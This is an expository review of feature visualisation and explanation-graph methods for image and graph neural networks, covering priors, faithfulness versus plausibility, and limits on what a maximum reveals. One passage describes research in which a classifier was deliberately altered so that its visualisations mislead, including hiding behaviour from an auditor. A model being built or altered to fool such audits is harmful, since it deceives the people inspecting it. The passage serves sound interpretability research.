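# Evaluating feature visualisation and synthesised-input explanations of neural networks

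## What these explanations are, and what would make one faithful

A neural network maps an input, such as a photograph or a molecule drawn as a graph, to an output, such as a class label, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements. Training adjusts the weights between those elements until the outputs on a large set of examples mostly match the labels people gave them. The resulting rule exists only as these weights, and researchers have developed many ways to describe it in terms people can follow. In one family of methods, an algorithm synthesises a new image or graph that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible, and people read the result as a picture of what that part has learned.

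The chosen part is a *unit*. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one filter that the network applies at every position of an image), a learned feature direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or a class output, the final number that scores, say, "banana". A unit's *activation* is the number it produces for a given input. *Activation maximisation* is the search for the input that makes this number as large as possible, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

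$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$. For images, the usual search computes how the activation would change with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Training changes the weights and holds the inputs fixed; here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The image that comes out, when someone offers it as an explanation of the unit, is a *feature visualisation*. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience, where, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, recount, experimenters study a brain cell by looking for its "preferred stimuli".

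In a well-known example from Google, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images that scored highly on an image classifier's output for "dumbbell". The images showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. In *Inceptionism*, they concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from the person lifting it, perhaps because no training photograph showed a dumbbell on its own. This explanation may well be right, but their post reports no test of it, and the images could be interpreted in other ways.

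### The same idea on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them: atoms and bonds, or people and friendships. A *graph neural network* (GNN) takes as input a list of features for each node, plus a table recording which nodes share an edge. Each layer gives every node a new set of features, computed from its own current features and those of its neighbours, so that after three layers a node's features can reflect anything up to three steps away. In the common variety known as a graph convolutional network, one layer computes

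$$X_{i+1} = f(D^{-1/2}\hat{A}D^{-1/2}X_iW_i).$$

Here $X_i$ holds the node features, $\hat{A}$ is the table of edges with each node also joined to itself, $D$ corrects for how many neighbours a node has, $W_i$ holds the trained weights, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. To classify a whole graph, the network then pools the node features, for instance by averaging them, and turns the result into class scores.

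An *explanation graph* is a graph that an algorithm synthesises to make a GNN predict a chosen class. In *XGNN*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a class whose members all contain a triangle of one red, one yellow and one blue node. A small subgraph that defines a class in this way is a *motif*. Their method looks for the graph $G$ that maximises $P(f(G) = c)$, the probability the GNN assigns to class $c$. If the method works, the coloured triangle should appear in the result. They also remarked that nobody yet knew whether GNNs base their predictions on motifs or on some other property of the graph.

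The most common motif in this literature is the house, which has five nodes. Four form a square, and the fifth forms a triangle with the top two. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a benchmark with 80 houses attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) added a set of 800 separate graphs, half containing a house and half a five-node ring.

### Explaining a class and explaining one prediction

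Feature visualisations and explanation graphs describe in general how a network treats a class or what drives a unit, while other methods explain a single prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did both in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They synthesised an image for each of several classes, without tying it to any particular photograph. They also produced saliency maps, each of which marks the pixels in one real photograph where a small change would most alter the class score.

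Names for this distinction vary. The widely read *Distill* article *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "attribution" for explaining single responses, while papers on graphs tend to use "instance-level" for single predictions and "model-level" for whole classes. Some papers even use "feature visualisation" for saliency maps, including *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

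According to Yuan and colleagues, someone who relies on explanations of single predictions may have to inspect a great many of them before trusting a model, whereas one explanation of a whole class takes less work but is less precise.

An explanation of a single prediction comes with a real input, so a tester can delete the highlighted part and see how the prediction changes. Li and colleagues describe a standard measure of this sort, fidelity, which is the class probability before the deletion minus the probability after it. A synthesised image or graph has no original to delete anything from. The explanation is a claim about all the inputs the network normally receives, and the synthesised object is usually not one of them.

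### Intended, learned and shown patterns

Three patterns are easy to confuse when someone looks at such a picture. The *intended pattern* is the one the designers want the model to use. The *learned pattern* is the one the model uses on its normal inputs. The *shown pattern* is the one a person reads from the explanation.

A model that makes almost no mistakes can still have learned a different pattern from the intended one. In the 800 graphs above, a house is a five-node ring with an extra edge that splits it into a triangle and a square. If triangles are rare in the rest of each graph, a GNN can separate the two classes by checking for a triangle and ignoring the square. Himmelhuber (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found something similar on the older house benchmark, where a square or a triangle alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the full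 house did.

A model may also learn no pattern for one of its classes. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a model for telling houses from cycles that learned only what a house is, and labelled a graph "cycle" when it found no house. This is a *default-class prediction*, in which the model predicts a class because evidence for the other class is absent. The model has no learned pattern for cycles, so no drawing of a cycle could correctly explain how it recognises them.

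The pattern a visualisation shows depends on the reader as well as on the picture. *Feature Visualization* includes an image that seems to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. It also presents several deliberately different images synthesised for the same unit. Some of these have no eyes, and the element they share is fur. Real photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first image was a valid maximum of the unit's activation, but people read too much into it.

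An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that the shown pattern matches the learned pattern. It is *plausible* to the extent that the shown pattern matches what people expect, which is usually the intended pattern. An *artefact* is anything in the explanation that comes from the synthesis procedure rather than the learned pattern. The most obvious artefacts are the fine, noisy textures that dominate images from an unconstrained search. These textures raise the activation but rarely occur in real photographs.

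The contrast between faithfulness and plausibility owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models but whose argument applies equally here. It argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Inspection measures plausibility instead. The paper objects on similar grounds to scoring explanations against answers that people supply, because those answers record what the model *should* do. This objection also applies to a popular score for graph explanations, the overlap between an explanation and the motif that the designers planted, which Li and colleagues class as a measure of plausibility. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) goes further and calls the comparison incorrect whenever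 the GNN does not rely on that motif.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

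They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so some mismatch is certain, and a search for a single counter-example will always succeed. For example, if a GNN uses only the triangle in the house but the explanation shows the whole house, the explanation contains the learned pattern plus an irrelevant square. There is no settled way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and each test is a proxy that relies on its own assumptions.

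### Four cases for a house detector

Suppose a team trains a GNN to recognise graphs containing a house, and the GNN scores well on test data. The team then synthesises an explanation graph for the house class. If we ignore differences of degree, there are four main possibilities.

| Name | Learned pattern | Shown pattern | Model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match | House | House | Right | Right |
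| Exposed fault | Triangle | Triangle | Wrong | Right |
| False alarm | House | Something else | Right | Wrong |
| Hidden fault | Triangle | House | Wrong | Wrong |

(A model can also learn one wrong pattern while the explanation shows a different wrong one. The team would then know that something was amiss and would look for it in the wrong place.)

The best outcome is a true match, but exposing a fault in the model is nearly as welcome, since finding faults is a main reason for making these pictures. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) seems to have exposed one. The GNN they studied reached 99.64% test accuracy on graphs with various motifs, but its explanation graph for "House-X", a house with both diagonals of the square drawn in, did not match that motif. When Wang and Shen attached similar but incorrect motifs to new graphs, the GNN classified more than half of the graphs as House-X.

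False alarms arise because the search can leave the range of realistic inputs. Wang and Shen acknowledge that the best-scoring graph may lie outside the training distribution, where it is a legitimate maximum but reveals little about how the model handles real graphs. For images, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately produced misleading visualisations. They added components to a trained classifier so that a unit which responds to feathers in natural photographs would yield a doughnut under feature visualisation. They also made the whole last layer display arbitrary pictures, while accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They grant that such tampering may seldom be a realistic threat, but it shows that a network's behaviour on ordinary inputs does not determine what feature visualisation will display.

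The hidden fault is the worst of the four, because nothing about it prompts anyone to check. It can come from the *prior*, meaning any constraint that keeps the synthesised input close to realistic data. *Feature Visualization* warns that when the prior is learned from real examples, it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the model under study and which from the prior. *GIN-Graph* (2025), for instance, synthesises explanation graphs with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce graphs that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In training data for the house class, the motif's triangle is always attached to a square. A generator that has learned this could draw complete houses for a GNN that responds to triangles alone. The fault can also be deliberate. Geirhos and colleagues mention a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour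 from an auditor.

### Why looking is not enough

Suppose the explanation graph contains many interconnected triangles but no squares. If the GNN learned to detect triangles, the explanation has exposed a fault. If it learned to detect houses and the search produced a graph unlike any real one, the explanation is a false alarm. Exactly the same graph can appear in both cases, so inspecting it can't show which one occurred. Test accuracy can't either, since both GNNs may be nearly perfect on data where triangles and houses occur together.

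A high class probability shows that this particular graph is enough to trigger the prediction, but not whether the same feature triggers it on ordinary graphs. Wang and Shen argue that a score close to 1 indicates that the explanation contains the features the GNN tries to detect. However, the search selects for a high score and can find one in any of the four cases. *GIN-Graph* accordingly says that prediction probability should not be the only measure of an explanation's quality.

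The dumbbell pictures are ambiguous in the same way. The network may need the arm to recognise a dumbbell, as its makers supposed, or it may recognise dumbbells well without one, and the arm appears because it adds a little to a score that was already high. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would help to decide between these explanations, but generating more pictures with the same procedure would not.

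Good-looking explanations are, if anything, harder to interpret. When an explanation shows the intended pattern, it is faithful exactly when the model has learned that pattern, which is what the team wanted to find out. Wang and Shen report that their explanation graph for the plain House class matched the motif exactly. Their follow-up tests covered classes whose pictures had looked suspicious, which did not include House. The picture is equally compatible with a GNN that relies on only part of the house, though a true match is the natural guess.

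Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the picture. Mathematical results can establish how much the maximum of a function reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. Measurements inside the network can be used to compare the units activated by a synthesised input with those activated by *natural exemplars*, real inputs that strongly activate the chosen unit. In prediction experiments, people or machine judges see the explanation and then forecast how the unit will respond to inputs they have not seen. Researchers can also deliberately put a *planted defect` or a known motif into a model, which gives them an answer to check the explanation against. In a *verification test*, they build new inputs from a rule that someone has read off an explanation and check whether the model classifies them as the rule predicts. Replications and case studies show whether a finding holds for other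 networks, search settings and research groups.

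## How the images and graphs are synthesised

Plain activation maximisation has a single term, the unit's activation. Nearly every method in use adds a second term that penalises unrealistic inputs. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, write the general search in this form:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; s(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

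Here $s(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on input $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the input departs from what the designers consider realistic, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the plain search. Most of the methods below differ mainly in their choice of $R$, or in how they otherwise build a preference for realistic inputs into the search.

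### Gradient ascent on an image

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The unit is a learned feature direction in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fine-tuned here on ten classes of photograph. The image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the search adjusts 150,528 numbers.

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Pad, shift, rescale and rotate the image by small random amounts, then crop it back to 224 × 224 pixels.
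3. Run the cropped image through the network and read off the unit's activation.
4. Subtract the penalties from the activation. The result is the objective.
5. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective would change with each of the 150,528 numbers. This is the same calculation that training uses for the weights.
6. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and go back to step 2.

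The search stops after a fixed number of rounds. For a feature that was most active on photographs of golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the noise first, and the final image had the texture of a golf ball.

### Where the noise comes from

If we leave out the transformations in step 2 and the penalties in step 4, the usual result is a field of fine speckle. Part of the reason is arithmetic. For small changes, the activation is roughly a linear function of the pixel values. If each value moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by about

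$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

a sum with 150,528 terms. Changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large increase. Nothing in this sum rewards a pixel for moving the same way as its neighbour, whereas in photographs neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The updates tend to produce *high-frequency* patterns, meaning patterns that vary rapidly from one pixel to the next.

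The design of the network probably contributes too. Many layers move their filters two pixels at a time, so some pixels feed into more filter positions than others, which can leave a faint checkerboard in the gradient. Researchers still don't fully understand why trained units respond so strongly to such patterns. *Feature Visualization* concluded that useful pictures need "a more natural structure", which the designer of the visualisation has to impose.

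### Penalties and random transformations

Flovik's objective contains two penalties:

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x),$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the activation of feature $l$. The norm penalty $\|x\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values and discourages extreme ones. The *total variation* $TV(x)$ measures how much each pixel differs from the neighbours below it and to its right:

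$$TV(x) = \sum_{k} \sqrt{d_k^2 + r_k^2}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference in value between pixel $k$ and the pixel below it, and $r_k$ is the difference between pixel $k$ and the pixel to its right. In each colour channel, $k$ runs over every pixel that has both of these neighbours.

Two single-channel images of 224 × 224 pixels illustrate the difference. One has a black left half (value 0) and a white right half (value 1). The other has the same number of black and white pixels, arranged as a fine chessboard. The norm penalty is 25,088 for both, but the total variation is 223 for the first and about 70,300 for the second, so only total variation penalises the chessboard more.

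Both penalties carry assumptions about what images look like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make these explicit. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big),$$

so the factor $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$ acts as a hidden statement about which images are likely. With the norm penalty, the statement is that every pixel follows a bell curve around zero, independently of all the others. With total variation, the likeliest images are blocks of flat colour. Photographs fit neither description, and Zhou and colleagues give over-smoothed pictures as an example of the trace such a penalty leaves.

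Random transformations work without an explicit penalty. Because the image is shifted, rotated and resized at every round, the search approximately maximises the average activation over many altered copies. A speckle that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves a few pixels, but a golf ball remains recognisable after a shift of eight pixels, the distance Flovik uses. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists jitter, rotation and scaling as standard options, alongside penalties on high frequencies and priors learned by generative models. Transformations also bias the image towards patterns that survive them. If a unit responds to the fine weave of a fabric or to a line at one exact angle, they will weaken the feature the picture should show.

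Another technique, *Fourier parametrisation*, has the search adjust waves instead of pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats this as the standard approach since *Feature Visualization*. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes of different widths and directions, so the search can still reach every image. Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which is the position of its crests. The program rebuilds the image from the waves before each pass through the network. Programmers usually scale the waves so that one step changes the broad ones more than the fine ones. The search then tends to build large shapes first and to settle on a smoother maximum than it would by adjusting pixels. This makes speckle less likely but doesn't rule it out.

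### Fixing the spectrum

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) turned this tendency into a strict rule. The method, known as MACO, holds the magnitudes constant at values typical of natural photographs and lets the search adjust only the phases. With $r$ for the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ for the phases and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the operation that adds the waves back into an image, the search is

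$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; s\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big).$$

Fine waves are weak in photographs, so they stay weak in MACO's images no matter how much the gradient would strengthen them. The fixed magnitudes also determine the sum of squared pixel values, so MACO needs no norm penalty and no $\lambda$ to tune. MACO can mask the image to highlight the areas that matter most to the unit.

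The constraint excludes many unnatural images but does not make the rest natural. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases, for example, looks like cloud or smoke. *Sparks of Explainability* therefore overstates the effect when it says the constraint ensures that the results "lie in the space of natural images". The constraint also excludes some patterns that do occur, such as a wall of even stripes that fills the frame, because such an image puts most of its strength into a few waves and the fixed spectrum does not allow this. However, MACO does not use a network trained to generate images, so it cannot introduce objects that such a network has learned.

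The outcome also depends heavily on the choice of unit. Yamauchi and colleagues took the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for a photograph and used MACO to synthesise an image that raised the sum of their activations. ResNet-18 assigned this image to the class it had predicted for the photograph in 92% of cases, but a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did so in only 11%. They then replaced the transformer's neurons with directions found by a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity in terms of many directions, few of which are active at once. This raised the share to 99%, but the same replacement in a version of ResNet-50 lowered it from 79% to 48%. When a synthesised image fails to trigger the class, the cause may therefore be a poor choice of unit rather than a poor choice of prior.

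### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (2025) applies its constraint inside the network, penalising differences between the distributions of activations produced by a synthesised image and by real photographs. Earlier methods of this kind often compared only means and variances, which is too crude for real images, according to the paper.

Two sets of activations can have the same mean and variance but different distributions. For example, the activations 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, as do 0.27, 0.27, 3.73 and 3.73. But the first set has one strong response and the second has two, which could be the difference between an image with one eye and an image with two. *VITAL* uses *sort matching*, which sorts both lists and compares the values at each position. The two sets in the example then differ at every position. *VITAL* combines this matching with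 a measure of which activations are relevant to the chosen unit.

The images sometimes resemble paintings, and the paper reports gains over MACO on several scores for recognisability. However, the prior now includes the network's responses to everything in the reference photographs. If nearly all the photographs for "dumbbell" include an arm, their activations will reflect arms as well as dumbbells. The matching term can then reward an image for showing an arm even if the class score does not depend on one. The relevance measure should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

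### Sampling images instead of maximising

All the methods described so far return a maximum, or at least a local one. In a space with this many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose each of an image's 150,528 values is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The most probable image is then a uniform grey, with every value zero, but nearly all images drawn this way lie at a distance of about 388 ($\sqrt{150{,}528}$) from it. Zhou and colleagues argue that activation maximisation has the same defect, because it finds extreme stimuli that give little information about the range of natural images on which a unit is active.

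Their alternative is to look for a whole distribution of images. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $q$ the distribution of images offered as the explanation. They choose the $q$ that solves

$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)] \ge m.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is the average of $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$ over images drawn from $q$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In words, the explanation should depart from natural images as little as possible while reaching an average activation of at least $m$. The solution is

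$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta \ge 0$ is set so that the average activation comes out at $m$.

The proof takes only a few lines. Rearranging the formula gives $\log(q/p) = \log(q/q_\beta) + \beta s - \log Z(\beta)$ for any $q$. Averaging over $q$ turns this into

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta).$$

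The first term on the right is never negative, and the second is at least $\beta m$. Both reach their minimum when $q = q_\beta$.

Suppose one natural image in a hundred activates a unit at level 5 and the others activate it at level 0. With $\beta = 1$, the strongly activating images go from 1% of the distribution to about 60%. With $\beta = 2$, they make up more than 99%. Within each group, the images keep their natural relative frequencies. If a unit responds to several kinds of object, sampling should therefore produce pictures of all of them, in proportion to how common they are, whereas ascent produces an image from whichever peak it reaches.

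Zhou and colleagues draw such images with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It can turn pure noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model estimates the clean image from the current noisy one. The sampler takes its usual small step towards that estimate, then adds a nudge, proportional to $\beta$, in the direction $\nabla s$ that would make the estimated image activate the unit more strongly. The diffusion model serves as $p$, so any bias in its training photographs carries over to the explanation.

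In the paper's own comparison, on 100 features of the image model DINOv3, human raters gave the resulting pictures an average clarity score of 2.92 on a four-point scale, against 1.92 for MACO's pictures at a similar level of activation. These ratings measure how easy the pictures are to interpret, and a diffusion model would probably do well on that whether or not its pictures are faithful.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears more directly on faithfulness. They added a second term to the guidance that rewarded images for matching a fixed text description, according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text agree. Across four images, the pictures changed completely and the CLIP score rose from about 4 to about 41, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. An auditor who checked only the activation would have accepted all four as pictures of the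 same feature. Zhou and colleagues use this result to criticise methods that steer the search with text or class labels, but a preference for natural images could have the same effect. They acknowledge that their own prior may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

### Why edges need a different search

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but an edge in a graph, such as a chemical bond, is recorded as either zero or one, so no such change turns one graph into another. Trying every possible graph is also impractical. Ten nodes form 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not share an edge, which makes about 35 trillion combinations before counting node types.

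Yuan and colleagues list two further difficulties. A vague image can still show a recognisable pattern, whereas an abstract graph is hard to draw and may mean nothing. Graphs in many fields must also obey strict rules, such as the limit of four bonds on a carbon atom. A graph either satisfies such a rule or breaks it, so the rule provides no gradient.

### Building a graph edge by edge

XGNN avoids needing a gradient through the graph by using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to take highly rewarded actions more often. The program here is a second GNN, the graph generator. It usually starts from a single node. At each step it selects a node in the graph, then a second node to connect to it with an edge. The second node is either already in the graph or a new one from a list of permitted types, such as carbon, nitrogen and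 oxygen.

The reward for step $t$, which produces the graph $G_{t+1}$, is

$$R_t = \Big[P(c \mid G_{t+1}) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\Big] + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[P(c \mid G^{(k)}) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\Big] + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}.$$

$P(c \mid G)$ is the probability that the GNN under study assigns to the target class, and $\ell$ is the number of classes. With two classes, the first bracket equals 0.4 for a graph classified with probability 0.9. For the sum, the generator completes the graph $m$ times from its current state (ten times in the published experiments), giving the graphs $G^{(k)}$. The reward includes their average score because an edge may not raise the score until later edges close a ring. The last term is negative if the graph breaks a rule. When the whole reward is negative, the program removes the new edge and goes back to the previous graph.

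For graphs, the prior is a set of handwritten rules that forbid duplicate edges, cap the number of nodes, and keep each atom within its permitted number of bonds. Yuan and colleagues note that their generated molecules might not be real compounds, because bond limits are the only chemical rules they included.

Growing graphs from a single starting node can also give a misleading impression of the rule a GNN uses. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, graphs grown from a carbon atom suggested that the GNN associated chlorine with the harmless class. When Yuan and colleagues tried other starting atoms, the generator also found graphs that contained chlorine and that the GNN classified as mutagenic. They read this as a possible limitation of the GNN.

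### Relaxing the edges

Wang and Shen object that writing rules by hand is laborious, and that in many fields nobody can state the rules precisely enough to program them. Their method, GNNInterpreter, makes gradient ascent possible by giving each pair of nodes $i,j$ a *probability* of sharing an edge, $\theta_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\omega_{ij})$. The sigmoid function turns any number $\omega_{ij}$ into a value between 0 and 1, and the search can change $\omega_{ij}$ gradually.

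The GNN still needs a graph as input, so the program has to sample one from these probabilities, and an ordinary random draw would block the gradient again. GNNInterpreter replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log\varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the "temperature" $\tau$ controls how sharp the result is. Take $\omega_{ij} = 1$, which is an edge probability of 0.73, and $\tau = 0.1$. If the random number is 0.5, the formula gives more than 0.99, effectively an edge. If it is 0.2, the result is about 0.02, effectively no edge. Over many draws, an edge appears about 73% of the time, as it should. But $\tilde a_{ij}$ now changes smoothly with $\omega_{ij}$, so the gradient exists. The GNN treats $\tilde a_{ij}$ as a weight on the message that passes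 between the two nodes. Node and edge types that come in categories get the same treatment. After the search, the program samples ordinary graphs from the final probabilities.

The objective is

$$\max_G \; \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar\psi_c\big).$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the GNN's score for class $c$ before the scores become probabilities. The graph's *embedding*, $\psi(G)$, is the list of numbers the GNN uses internally to represent the whole graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. The cosine is 1 when $\psi(G)$ and $\bar\psi_c$ point in the same direction. The weight $\mu$ determines how strongly the search favours graphs that are typical of the class, as measured by the GNN's embeddings. Without this term, the search can reach higher scores with graphs that look nothing like the training data, as Wang and Shen found for one class of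 molecules.

Further penalties affect the size and shape of the explanation graph, regardless of what the GNN has learned. One applies when the expected number of edges exceeds a chosen budget, because the graph could otherwise keep growing by repeating a pattern that scores well. Another encourages a connected graph by pushing edges that share a node towards similar probabilities.

A prior built from the GNN's own embeddings needs no outside knowledge, but it can fail in two ways. It may be too permissive, because an embedding need not capture every way a graph is odd. *GIN-Graph* shows two useless explanations for the harmless class of molecules, one with nearly every pair of atoms joined and the other a simple chain. Both had a class probability of almost 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9. The prior may also penalise a correct answer. In a dataset where motifs of four or five nodes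 sit inside graphs of more than fifty, *GIN-Graph* found that the embeddings of the bare motifs lay far from those of the full graphs. A search that favours typical embeddings will then tend to move away from the bare motif, even when the motif is exactly what the GNN detects.

### Learning to imitate real graphs

GIN-Graph trains a generator against a discriminator. The generator $g$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a table of edges and a table of node features, using a smooth sampling technique much like GNNInterpreter's. The discriminator $D$ is a GNN that learns to give high scores to real graphs of the class and low scores to generated ones. With $f$ for the GNN under study, the generator minimises

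$$-\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[D(g(z))\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(g(z)),\,c\big).$$

The first term falls when the discriminator scores the generated graphs as real. The second, the cross-entropy, falls when $f$ assigns them to class $c$ with high probability. The discriminator minimises its average score for generated graphs minus its average score for real ones, plus a penalty that keeps its scores from changing too steeply between real and generated graphs. Training improves both networks together.

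This prior is much richer than a list of rules, but it imitates everything in its training graphs, including features unrelated to the class. When trained on the full fifty-node graphs, the generator mostly reproduced their overall layout, with a dense cluster where the motif should be and sparse connections elsewhere. The method therefore includes an optional pruning stage, which repeatedly deletes a fraction of the nodes from each training graph and uses the class probability from $f$ to decide whether to keep each deletion. On the motif dataset, pruning left the motifs intact, although even the most aggressive setting never isolated one completely. On molecules, it sometimes broke the carbon rings, and a generator trained on the damaged graphs could then produce chemically unrealistic molecules. A reader unaware of the pruning might wrongly attribute a missing ring to the classifier.

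### The dilemma of priors

Every method above has to balance the unit's activation against a preference for certain inputs. With $\lambda = 0$, the search can exploit inputs that the network never normally receives, and the picture may consist mostly of artefacts. When $\lambda$ is very large, the activation has almost no influence, and the search returns the input with the highest score under the prior, which would be the same for every unit. Useful values of $\lambda$ lie between these extremes but still involve a trade-off.

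If two inputs, $A$ and $B$, activate the unit equally, their objectives differ by $\lambda\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)$, and any $\lambda$ above zero determines which scores higher. Even a weak prior therefore fully determines the parts of a picture that don't affect the unit's activation. This is how a generator trained on house graphs can produce a complete house for a GNN that responds only to triangles.

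A strong prior can also remove something the model does use. Suppose that a photographer's watermark in the corner of an image raises a classifier's "horse" score by 3 points. The search will include the watermark only if doing so adds less than 3 points in penalties. A diffusion model trained on clean photographs would make watermarks very improbable, so the picture could show a realistic horse with no watermark, hiding the classifier's defect. The opposite error occurs if most of the horse photographs used to train a generative model carried the watermark, because it would then draw the watermark even for a classifier whose score did not depend on it. In the four cases for the house detector, strengthening the prior makes false alarms less likely but hidden faults more likely.

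Better tuning cannot fully solve this, because a prior penalises unusual inputs, and both artefacts and inputs that reveal genuine defects are often unusual. A model of natural images may assign equally low probability to adversarial speckle in a corner and to a small mark there that the network has learned to rely on. Telling them apart requires information about how the network behaves on real inputs, which neither the prior nor the maximum provides.

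People often choose the settings by looking at the results, which adds another prior that isn't in the equations. To compare its method with GNNInterpreter, *GIN-Graph* ran GNNInterpreter with 1,000 different sets of hyperparameters and selected the best explanation graphs using "observation and prior knowledge of the datasets". It selected its own from 1,000 generated graphs by the same criterion. This treated both methods alike, but it favoured graphs that looked plausible. If the GNN had learned to detect only triangles, a graph that correctly showed a lone triangle would probably have lost to one that showed the whole house.

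## Mathematical results on what a maximum reveals

Even if the problems with priors were solved and a search returned the exact input that most strongly activates a unit, free of artefacts, a reader would still have to infer from that one input how the unit responds to all the others. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of function, this inference cannot be guaranteed to be correct.

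### Predicting a function from its extremes

They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, into an activation between 0 and 1. A user receives four pieces of information,

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}),$$

which are the inputs where the activation is lowest and highest, and the activation at each. Real users usually have less than this, because a search may stop at a local maximum and a typical feature visualisation leaves out the minimum. The user then applies some rule $D$, called a *decoder*, to predict the activation at every other input. The decoder can be a formula or a person's judgement, since the proofs place no limits on it. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation at any input, written $\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty$.

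This section uses prediction as a proxy for understanding. A picture that helps someone understand what a unit detects should also help them predict how the unit will respond to a new image.

One decoder always achieves something, which is to guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every input. Proposition 1 states that this guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

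The proof is immediate, because no activation lies further than that from the midpoint. The guess makes no use of the two pictures.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can be sure of doing better. For every function $f$ and every decoder $D$, there is a function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

This remains true even if the user knows that $f$ is a neural network or belongs to one of several narrower classes, because $f'$ can come from the same class.

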